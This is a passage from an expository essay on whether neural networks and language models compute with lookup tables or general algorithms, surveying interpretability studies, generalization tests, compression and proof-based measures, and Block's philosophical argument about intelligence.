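Partial results inside the network are better evidence. Every transformer has to work with them, but the kind differs. In the doubling method, an early layer has the exact result for a short stretch of the input, while Othello-GPT's early layers seem to contain a rough estimate of the whole board. Probes can distinguish the two. With doubling, their readings should be correct for stretches up to a certain length that grows with each layer, as Li, Guo and Andreas found for reshuffled objects. With rules that are only usually right, the readings should sometimes change back and forth before they settle, as Lin and colleagues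 saw for many squares in Othello.

Predicting some of the rules from the others would be more convincing still. Researchers could write a short program that generates the rules of the neurons handling one half of the Othello board, then use it to predict the rules for the other half. They could then replace the neurons for that half with the predicted rules. If the network's moves stayed as accurate, its rules would have a short common description, even though it stores each one separately. If the program needed a new exception for almost every square, "bag of heuristics" would be the better name. Singh and colleagues have replaced neurons with simple rules, but they fitted each rule to its own neuron, so their test doesn't show whether one program could generate them all.

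## What success and failure on unfamiliar inputs reveal

Predicting half of Othello-GPT's rules from the other half would require full access to the network's weights. Researchers can also study a network without access to its weights, by giving it inputs unlike its training data and examining where it fails.

A table of observed pairs fails on any input it doesn't contain. A bag of heuristics gets a new input right when enough of its rules apply and happen to be correct, so it should succeed on some groups of new inputs and fail on others. A general algorithm should work on every input in its range, though it may fail completely outside that range, as the modular-addition network does with numbers above 112.

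Random test inputs can easily miss rare failures. If a network fails on one input in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of finding no failures. Othello-GPT played legally even when its training left out a quarter of all possible games, so it wasn't relying on a memorized table of games, but it could still have been using a collection of rules. Tests are more informative when they use inputs that the candidate mechanisms would handle differently.

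### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan, using the start and end points of real taxi rides and a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave a start and a destination, followed by the compass directions from one to the other. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with distances slightly altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random routes.

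On new pairs of start and destination, 96% to 99% of the networks' routes were possible, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest. Nearly every next turn was legal. A linear probe could read the current intersection from the networks' activity at least 91% of the time.

However, producing legal next steps is weak evidence that a network has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A system that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

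They therefore designed two tests that use longer continuations. The first compares two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are valid after both routes, so the network should accept the same ones after each. The researchers sampled 30 continuations that the network accepted after one route and checked whether it also accepted them after the other. A single disagreement counted as a failure.

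The second test takes two routes that lead to different situations, so that some continuations are possible after the first but not the second. For example, going east and then north may be possible from one corner but not from another. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real. Vafa and colleagues also ran both tests on the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained, using board positions instead of intersections.

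| Training data | Same situation treated alike | Different situations: precision | Different situations: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes, altered distances | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random routes | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Championship Othello games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random Othello games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first two networks probably scored low partly because of their training task. A network that has seen only shortest routes should give a very low probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, and the tests then count that turn as missing from the network's map.

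This explanation doesn't apply to the random-route network, but the first test is very strict. If the 30 continuations contain 1,500 turns in all, one random inconsistency in about 2,200 turns is enough to fail half of the pairs. On a test that compared only the next turn, this network scored 100%.

Its errors don't look random, though. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from its routes, keeping the intersections in their real places. Wherever a route took an impossible turn, they added whichever new street allowed the largest number of the turns that followed. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. When they instead built a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate, it was much closer to the real one.

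The researchers also tested detours by replacing some of a network's turns with other legal ones and making it continue from there. A system that searched a correct map would plan a new route. With 1% of turns replaced, the share of the shortest-route network's routes that were possible fell from 99% to 69%, and with 10% replaced it fell to 8%. But the random-route network still gave possible routes 97% of the time with half its turns replaced. One reply to the study is that a network can have a map even if the map is poor, and the random-route network seems to be a good example.

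Detours had a similar effect in Othello. When researchers replaced 1% of moves, the network trained on championship games completed only 66% of games legally. The network trained on random games completed at least 96% legally at every replacement rate they tried.

That network passes all of these tests almost perfectly, yet the neuron studies found hundreds of narrow rules in networks trained this way. The tests are good at detecting whether a network's behaviour fits one consistent board, but they don't show whether the network tracks that board with a compact procedure or a large number of local rules.

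### Planetary orbits

While detours change only the inputs, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) changed the task in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They compare the question of whether a model can apply what it learned to new tasks to the step from Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses, to Newton, who explained them with a force that also applies to many other problems.

Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions of a planet's next position accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. The researchers then fine-tuned it (continued its training on a new task) to output the gravitational force on a planet. For the eight planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's predictions at the other points were poor.

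In a larger experiment with thousands of systems, they searched for a formula that matched the network's output. It should have been

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance plays no part. As a check, the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and it led to Newton's law all five times. The examples therefore contained enough information for a system that already described the planets in those terms.

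An experiment with Othello gave every board in a small set a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a network to predict the labels from some of the move sequences. If the network had learned to represent sequences as boards, it should give the same label to sequences that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained network was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, which would be expected if it had learned to track legal moves more than discs.

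But other results in the same paper indicate that the network had learned something about the discs that it could reuse. Previous training on Othello raised a transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% on the new task of determining which colour had more discs. It also helped with two other questions about the board.

Fine-tuning may also fail to use the representation researchers are looking for, even if the network contains it, because it adjusts the weights in whatever way reduces the error on a few examples. A small experiment in the paper illustrates the problem. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, a planet's position at 450 points and the force at ten of them, without saying that those ten values were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other points were poor. All three models could have stated Newton's law if asked, so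 a system's failure to apply a law to an unlabelled task is weak evidence that it doesn't contain the law.

In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, one of the researchers explains that the team asked only whether the models have done this so far, not whether they could.

### Ellipses or forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to the format of the data. The orbit network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. Each token's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the network, started out random, so nothing indicated that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. After training, the best linear fit between the embeddings and the true coordinates had an R² of only 0.86. In this learned map of space, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. Newton's law depends on distance, and a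 network with such a poor map can't compute distances well.

Researchers trained new transformers on simpler orbits and gave them the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors built up from step to step until the predicted planets fell into the sun. Adding noise to the training inputs largely fixed this, and the networks then predicted orbits well. Their internal representations depended on how many past positions they could use.

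With 100 past positions, linear probes could read the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probes read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²,

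and the acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees a long stretch of the orbit can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve, which gave more accurate predictions.

On this account, the network with 100 positions had learned a compact method that works for every orbit of this kind, but the method was Kepler's rather than Newton's. One of the paper's authors argues on the blog kindxiaoming that such a network still has a world model, just as Newton's formula for kinetic energy still counts as a model even though it fails near the speed of light.

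These results don't fully answer the original study. The new orbits all had a sun of the same strength, so the networks never had to work out a mass. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes, so we still don't know whether the network uses the force. And knowing the ellipse helps little with a new task such as calculating the force, which is what the original study tested.

### Two ways to sort a list

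A network can also learn a method that works perfectly on ordinary test inputs and fails on longer ones. Researchers call success on longer inputs length generalization. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of a two-layer transformer to sort 16 different whole numbers. The copies had the same training data and differed only in their random starting weights.

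All copies of the network learned to sort lists of 16 without errors. When the researchers switched off the attention in the second layer, some copies still sorted every list, while others got almost none right. The copies that needed only one attention layer failed on longer lists, while those that used both sorted them almost perfectly.

To write the next number in a sorted list, the network has to find the smallest number larger than the last one it wrote. In the one-stage copies, attention picks out several candidates just above the last number, and later parts of the network seem to select one. This becomes difficult when the numbers are close together. In a sorted list of 16 numbers between 1 and 256, only about 6% of the numbers are followed by the next integer, compared with about half in a list of 128.

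The one-stage copies couldn't sort a run of consecutive numbers even in a short list. Random lists of 16 almost never contain such a run, so the weakness rarely showed until longer lists made these runs common.

In the two-stage copies, the first attention layer often handles close neighbours alone. For wider gaps, it seems to give the second layer an upper limit, so the second layer can search between the last number and that limit. At typical gaps, the second layer attended most to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

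Both methods score 100% on inputs of the training length, so an ordinary test can't show which one a copy uses. Small differences at the start of training determined which method a copy learned. When the starting weights in both layers had a scale of 0.01, 26% of copies became two-stage. All of them did when the second layer's scale was raised to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's was raised to 0.012 instead.

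Doing better on one task does not make the more elaborate method the real algorithm. When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the pattern reversed, and the one-stage copies did better on longer lists. The two-stage copies had trouble when many numbers were close to the smallest. Neither the number of stages nor the simplicity of a method predicts how well it will work on longer lists, so researchers have to know which inputs it gets wrong and how common those inputs become as the lists grow.

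### Games without instructions

Failures like these come mostly from small networks trained on a single task. The evidence from large language models has changed quickly. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original ARC puzzles, each of which has its own rule. Critics used to cite ARC as proof that language models only fill in memorized templates.

The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the controls and the goal by experimenting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September 2026 results for OpenAI's flagship model on private games. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software, which lets a model keep only the notes it writes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, under the same conditions. Claude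 Opus 5 had reached about 30% in July.

With the same weights and on the same games, Astra scored up to 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns. Much of the shortfall under standard conditions therefore did not come from an inability to work out the rules. This is a good reason for caution about treating failures on unfamiliar inputs as evidence that a model lacks an ability.

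With the second kind of software, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. It recorded each game's positions, rules and planned moves in a compact shorthand of its own. Neither a stored solution to each game nor a fixed template with a few blanks can explain this. But the games are deterministic, have definite goals and draw on basic ideas that people also bring to them. A model with a large stock of such ideas could combine them to describe a new game. ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence.

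### Problems without known answers

The answers to most tests may have been in a model's training data. Using open problems in mathematics largely avoids this. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so guessing "true" or "false" gets no credit.

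Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI systems a budget of $300 for each of 68 problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). Its failures reveal very little about how it works, because mathematicians had also failed to solve these problems. The two successes are much more informative. According to Epoch AI (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the problems by late October, all after June 2026, the latest published training-data cutoff among the tested models.

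The dates matter because GPT-5 was once credited with solutions that had already been published. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that the model had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found the solutions in papers that Thomas Bloom, who keeps the problem list, didn't know about (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It is still conceivable that an unnoticed paper solves one of the newer problems, though less likely, since Bloom chose them carefully. A Lean check also doesn't establish that the formal statement matches the original problem, which a mathematician has to confirm.

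If those checks hold, Astra can't have retrieved the two proofs, because nobody had written them. It could still have retrieved their parts, since each of a proof's many steps may use a theorem or trick that appears many times in the training data. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution to another problem that was new because it used an existing branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to that problem before.

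Suppose a model has stored 1,000 techniques and a proof needs ten of them in the right order (these numbers are invented). There are 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ possible sequences, far too many to store. The two-rule adder from the beginning also combines stored entries, on a smaller scale.

A table of techniques can't choose the right sequence by itself. The choice could come from a general method of reasoning, or from many narrow rules about which technique tends to help in which situation, combined with a lot of trial and error. Each model had up to 72 hours per problem, and Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step, so a system can make many bad guesses and still find a valid proof. For some solutions, Epoch AI publishes the whole transcript, including the model's reasoning and the code it ran. These transcripts could show how many dead ends came before a proof, but not what the network computed when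 it chose the next step.

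## Measuring how table-like a network is

Tests on unfamiliar inputs show where a network's method works, but not how much of the method consists of stored answers. Researchers have therefore tried to measure the difference between a table and a compact method more directly, using a network's weights, proofs of its accuracy or the documents it learned from.

### Description length

The minimum description length principle compares explanations of the same data by how short they are. The best explanation has the smallest total of

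bits to describe the explanation + bits to describe the data, given the explanation.

A lookup table reduces the second amount to zero but raises the first by just as much, so it saves nothing.

For a trained network, the first amount would ideally be the length of the shortest program that produces its weights. No general method can compute this length, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues tried this in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) on transformers learning arithmetic modulo 113. With an ordinary file compressor, the compressed size barely changed during training, because the weights are full of random digits left over from the start of training, and random digits don't compress.

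Before compressing the networks, they then rounded the weights and replaced the matrices with simpler ones, going as far as they could without changing the loss by more than a fixed amount. This compressed the networks 30 to 40 times better and showed clearly that the compressed size rose while a network memorized its training examples and fell as it began to get held-out examples right. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar penalty never generalized, and their compressed size stayed high. Compressed size can be measured without knowing the final algorithm, unlike the two loss measurements that Nanda and colleagues used for modular addition.

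However, the result depends on the compressor. When DeMoss and colleagues only rounded the weights, the estimates were about twice as large, and the rise and fall disappeared for addition and subtraction networks trained with weight decay. So a large file may only mean that the compressor missed a pattern.

In theory, a short enough description also guarantees good performance on new inputs. DeMoss and colleagues use a formula that limits the error on new inputs to the training error plus roughly √(K/2n), where K is the description length in bits and n is the number of training examples. Their addition networks trained on about 2,550 sums, so K would have to be below about 5,100 bits for this limit to fall below 100% error. None of their networks had such a short description, although the rotation method needs only a few frequencies and a one-line formula. Compressed size is useful for following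 a network through training, but it is a poor estimate of how compact the network's method is.

DeMoss and colleagues go further and suggest that this fall in complexity is the central mechanism behind grokking. That is harder to establish, because the fall and grokking happen together. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) reports similarly timed drops in its own measures of complexity, but it presents the explanation only as a hypothesis about transformers.

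### Proof length

Understanding how a network works should make it easier to prove that it works. Checking every input gives the network's exact accuracy without any understanding. A table of unrelated answers requires checking every entry, because any of them could be wrong. But if one mechanism produces many answers, a single check can cover all of them.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one attention head and no MLP layer. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one makes the attention to it about 3.4 times as strong, so in the list 12, 49, 20, 50, the head attends mostly to 50.

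Checking every input means running the network on 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists. The researchers used the structure of the attention head to prove that the network must be right on a list if it is right on certain simpler lists, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations of three numbers, and each needs only a few checks. Still shorter proofs use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, so they only have to cover the 64² = 4,096 pairs of numbers.

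| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every list | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Combinations of three numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers (best result) | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee falls because a proof has to cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Among proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues got better guarantees for networks whose attention matched the explanation more closely. The guarantee therefore partly measures how accurate the explanation is.

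*Modular addition without black-boxes* applies the same approach to the pizza method for addition modulo 59. It explains the MLP layer's doubling of angles with an integral over φ from −π to π:

∫ ReLU[cos(θ(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(θc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos θ(a+b−c)

Here θ = 2πk/59, and ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero. Each neuron has its own value of φ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. The values of φ are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the rectangles add up to nearly the right area.

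A full check of the layer would cover 512 neurons on each of 59² = 3,481 pairs of numbers, or about 1.8 million neuron values. The integral gives a limit on the error based on the gaps between the values of φ, and the work grows only with the number of neurons plus the modulus, 512 + 59 = 571. The limit is loose, but nobody could obtain one with so little work for a table of unrelated answers.

A short proof is therefore strong evidence that the network uses a compact method. The lack of one is much weaker evidence that it uses a lookup table, because researchers may not have found the method yet.

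### Loss curvature

Another approach is to measure how many inputs each part of the weights matters for. If a model has memorized a text, a small change to the weights in the wrong direction ruins its recitation, so the loss on that text curves sharply upwards in that direction. But different texts depend on different directions, so when the curvature is averaged over many texts, the directions used for memorization look flat and the shared ones look curved. As an invented example, if one text in 1,000 has a curvature of 50 in some direction and the others have none, the average is 0.05, compared with 1 for a direction in which every text has a curvature of 1.

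In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used this to remove memorized material. They estimated the average curvature from a sample of training data, then split the MLP weights in a few layers into components and deleted the flattest ones.

One test of the method used an image network that had learned random labels for 10% of its training photographs. Before the edit, the network gave the random label for 81.6% of those photographs and the true label for 10.5%. Afterwards, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%, and its accuracy on new photographs rose slightly. This is strong evidence that the deleted components held memorized labels.

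They then edited three layers of OLMo 2 7B, a language model:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% for naming a company's chief executive, but barely changed for common relations, such as a country's largest city. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as before but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260.

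Average curvature indicates how widely the sampled text uses a component, not what the component does, so it doesn't establish that the model does arithmetic with a table. Most text contains no sums, so even a general adder could have low average curvature. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the flat components could contain precise structure, such as the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found. A slight disturbance is also more likely to spoil arithmetic than many other tasks, since it can change 260 to 220 but leave a true-or-false answer unchanged.

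Curvature may also be more informative about a whole model than about single items. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measured curvature in image generators with respect to the image rather than the weights. This measure helped show when a model was memorizing, but not how many copies of a particular image were in the training data.

### Influence of training documents

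A model needs documents that state a fact to store that fact, but it can learn a procedure from documents that demonstrate the procedure with other numbers. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) looks for this difference in two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights.

Measuring a document's influence on an answer exactly requires retraining the model without it, which takes far too much computation to repeat for millions of documents. The researchers instead used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an answer would change if a document had been given more or less weight in training. For each model, they ranked 5 million training documents this way for 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line through two points.

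For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%. The low figures for mathematics weren't due to a lack of calculations in the sample. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents outside the top 500 that contained the result of a step, such as 7 − 4 = 3.

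The influential documents more often showed how to do the calculation. For the slope questions, the 100 most influential documents included code or formulas for finding a slope in 16 of 20 cases with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others, whereas the answers to different factual questions mostly depended on different documents.

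These results are good evidence that the models didn't retrieve whole answers. But they concern only where the skill came from, and documents about slopes could teach a model either one general method or many narrow rules. The sample also contained only 2.5 billion tokens, so worked answers elsewhere in the training data might have mattered more. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the worked steps they found had little influence. In the larger model, however, influence was more concentrated in a few documents for mathematical answers than for factual ones. This fits their account less well, because we might expect a general skill to draw on more documents.

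Arithmetic therefore resembles fact recall when researchers measure curvature, but not when they measure influence. Both results make sense if a model learns arithmetic from many worked examples and performs it with specialized components that most text doesn't use.

### A dispute over one small network

Short proofs, like most claims about mechanisms, depend on researchers having identified the mechanism correctly. A dispute over group multiplication shows how difficult this can be. In the most closely studied version of the task, a network with only one layer of neurons receives two reshufflings of five objects and has to output the single reshuffling that has the same effect as applying one and then the other.

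Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that such networks represent each reshuffling as a matrix, multiply the two matrices and compare the product with every candidate answer. With one common type of matrix, a candidate scores higher the more objects it puts in the same place as the right answer. This extends the rotation method for modular addition to other operations. But the method's formula for the scores accounted for only 59% of their variation in one network trained on five objects, compared with 95% to 98% in networks trained on addition modulo 113.

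In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues used the same design and found what they considered a different algorithm. In their account, neurons sort reshufflings into sets called cosets, such as all those that put object 1 in position 5. Each neuron receives one number from each of the two reshufflings, and the numbers cancel out when the combined reshuffling belongs to the neuron's coset. If the neuron is active, the combined reshuffling is therefore not in that coset. With five objects and five positions, 25 such cosets are enough to identify the answer. Stander and colleagues wrote that they had completely reverse-engineered the network.

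The matrix account describes a single formula, and the coset account describes a collection of yes-or-no rules. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both describe individual neurons correctly but neither explains how the neurons work together. The matrix account doesn't explain how the neurons carry out the multiplication. The coset account allows many different weights, some of which would give wrong answers.

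The missing structure was a set of points that every reshuffling maps onto itself, much as turning a tetrahedron makes its corners change places. The network has at least one neuron for each pair of points, and their combined output depends only on how a candidate differs from the right answer. Networks learn one type of matrix much more often than another of the same size because the first needs five points and 25 neurons, while the second needs ten points and 100 neurons.

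Wu and colleagues then turned both the coset account and their own account into proofs that give a lower bound on a network's accuracy, and applied them to 100 networks. The coset proof gave a bound of 0% for every network. The proof based on their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every pair. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and many of these differed from the proposed mechanism, for example because some pairs of points had no neuron.

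A guarantee of 0% doesn't show that the coset account is false, because Wu and colleagues had to translate the account into a proof themselves, and they accept that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. But when they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, the results were in the same direction as the original ones, so passing those tests was weak evidence for the account.

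### Several explanations and their remainders

Sometimes more than one explanation passes every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the network's internal activity.

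For example, a network that detects whether exactly one of two inputs is on could be checking for "at least one, but not both" or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These descriptions are equally short, so the choice between them hardly matters, but such a choice matters a great deal when one candidate is a formula and the other is a long list of narrow rules, as in the dispute about how language models add.

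A related problem is that an explanation can account for a high percentage of a network's behaviour but leave most of the information the network stores unexplained. This problem also affects the studies of addition in language models. Suppose the school method explains a network's answers to 95% of the 10,000 two-digit sums, and the network looks up the other 500 in a table. Storing those 500 answers takes about 3,800 bits, roughly nine times as many as storing the 100 single-digit sums that the school method needs.

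The remainder may also be harmless noise. In the networks that pick the largest number, the main pattern in the attention weights is about 600 times as strong as the next one. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each of the underlying matrices separately and assumed that the small errors combine in the worst possible way, the guarantee became useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. A weak guarantee therefore can't show whether the remainder is an undiscovered table or noise.

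### Checks on explanations, and on large models

Deleting the remainder is a more direct test, and Nanda and colleagues' formula for modular addition passed it. Researchers can also check whether an experiment can count against an explanation by repeating the experiment on a network that they know works differently, as Wu and colleagues did. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they test accuracy and simplicity together.

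So far, these proofs cover only very small networks. DeMoss and colleagues cite a 2024 study that derived the first meaningful guarantees for large language models from the models' description length, but this required training the models in a specially compressible form.

With ordinary language models, researchers mostly test whether a measure predicts the effect of a change. Ruis and colleagues removed the documents with the highest estimated influence from the fine-tuning data of a model with 7 billion weights, then retrained it. The model's accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. Merullo and colleagues found that their edit most harmed the tasks whose inputs most strongly activated the flat components. This confirms that the model uses those components for arithmetic, but the result would be the same whether the components held a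 table of sums or a general adder that is useful for few texts.

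## What the findings mean for Block's lookup-table argument

Whether a network adds with a lookup table or a general algorithm bears on its intelligence only if intelligence depends on how a system reaches its answers. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* is the classic argument that it does. The paper opposes defining intelligence as simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. Block arrived at this definition by fixing flaws in the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart.

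Block's conversation machine can reply sensibly for an hour because its programmers stored a sensible reply to everything a person could type in that time. Yet Block thinks that anyone who knows how it works will credit it with only "the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, being able to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

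### What the argument excludes

Psychologism doesn't require a machine to think as people do. Block imagines Martians who converse, trade and write for journals as we do, although their minds work differently. One species might reason directly with sentences of its language, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. He counts both as intelligent. His argument rules out at least one kind of processing as intelligent but leaves many others open.

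The defect of Block's conversation machine might seem to be that it borrows its replies. In an example of Block's, a man called Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so his brilliant play is no evidence of his own ability. Likewise, if the machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of it first. Critics could say much the same of language models, which learn from text that people wrote.

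But Block denies in a footnote that borrowing is the basic problem. He argues that if a cosmic accident had produced the same machine, with no programmers, it would be just as unintelligent, because its information processing would still be "of the most elementary sort". He also accepts that designers could give a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and that its intelligence would then be its own. By this standard, whether a network is intelligent depends on how it processes information, not on whether it learned from human text.

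Block is much less definite about what the processing must be like for a system to be intelligent. He says his machine lacks a certain "richness", which may have to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and he admits he can't say much more. His argument therefore gives a clear example of a system without intelligence, but no criterion for deciding whether other systems are intelligent.

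*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, rejects his argument altogether. It argues that the lookup-table machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If this is right, we would not, in principle, need to look inside a network to judge its intelligence. Looking inside would still be useful in practice, because a test covers only a few inputs and the mechanism determines what the network does on the others.

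### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman replaces the question about intelligence with a more manageable one: does a language model process information through internal representations, or does it only look up stored answers? He proposes four conditions. If an internal state R meets all of them, the system represents some feature z:

- **Information:** R carries information about z.
- **Exploitability:** the system can adjust its behaviour to that information.
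- **Behaviour:** using the information enables behaviour related to z that survives small changes in the circumstances.
- **Role:** R is among the causes of that behaviour.

The amount of information is the reduction in uncertainty about z that comes from knowing R:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

Here H(z) is the uncertainty about z, in bits, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. For example, adding the last digits produces a carry in 45% of two-digit sums, so a person who doesn't know the numbers has about 0.99 bits of uncertainty about the carry. Knowing an internal state that always matches the carry removes all of that uncertainty, while knowing a state unrelated to the carry removes none.

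Carrying information about something isn't enough to represent it, because almost everything carries information about something. Yetman gives the example of a street map of Toronto, which also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A person who navigates with the map uses the information about streets, but nothing they do depends on the information about ink, so in that use the map represents the streets and not the ink.

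Yetman then argues that language models don't always act as lookup tables. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, so he looks for cases where models succeed on inputs they haven't seen. For example, Othello-GPT played legally after training that left out a quarter of all games. In a 2022 experiment, Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model 60 colour codes with their names, all from one part of the colour range, and asked it to name colours from another part. The correct name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers paired codes and names at random.

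The model might have seen lists of colour codes in training, so Patel and Pavlick systematically changed all the pairings. Each code now had a different name, but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model did equally well, at 36%. It is hard to see how it could have memorized the new pairings, but it got almost two thirds of the answers wrong, so it may have been using a rather crude rule.

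Yetman accepts that models sometimes look up their answers, and he notes that lookup tables are also central to computers and human brains. The memorized books described earlier are therefore consistent with his view.

He also accepts that success on new inputs doesn't by itself show that a system uses a representation. In his example, a driver called Maha has to pick up her children from school, from a starting point she hasn't driven there from before. She may use a map, but she may also try every street in turn, or follow a rule that happens to work in her city, such as taking every second right turn. Her success doesn't show which method she used.

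### Why held-out inputs don't exclude Block's table

Block's table is complete, so it contains the inputs that a tester holds out of training. A defender of the lookup view could therefore claim that training somehow filled in the entries for those inputs.

This claim is untenable for large tasks because a network can't store a big enough table. At 3.6 bits per weight, Othello-GPT could store around 90 million bits, which is fewer than four bits for each possible sequence of ten moves. That isn't enough to list which of the 50 empty squares are legal moves, and most games go on much longer.

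A lookup table for conversations is even less feasible. Block's argument needs only a logically possible machine, so this doesn't harm it, but it is a serious problem for anyone who claims that an actual network works like that machine.

For small tasks, though, a complete table can fit in the network. The modular-addition network had room for one, and so would almost any modern network that adds two-digit numbers. But training only adjusts the weights to fit the examples, so the network would still need some way to get the right entries for held-out sums. If they came from a pattern that the entries share, the network would contain more than a list of independent entries. The case against the complete table therefore has to rest on evidence about the network's internal structure.

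### One change and many answers

Changing one entry in a full table of two-digit sums changes one answer, but a pupil who uses the school method and comes to believe that 7 + 8 = 16 gets the wrong answer to all 199 sums that use 7 + 8. The answer is one too high if the digits are in the units place, ten too high if they are in the tens place, and 11 too high for 77 + 88, which has them in both. Anyone who knows about the pupil's mistake can predict all these errors.

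The strongest test for telling a lookup table from other mechanisms is to alter one of the network's internal states and see which answers change. Researchers first predict which answers should change if the state represents what they think it does. The more answers change as predicted, the less the network resembles a list of separate replies.

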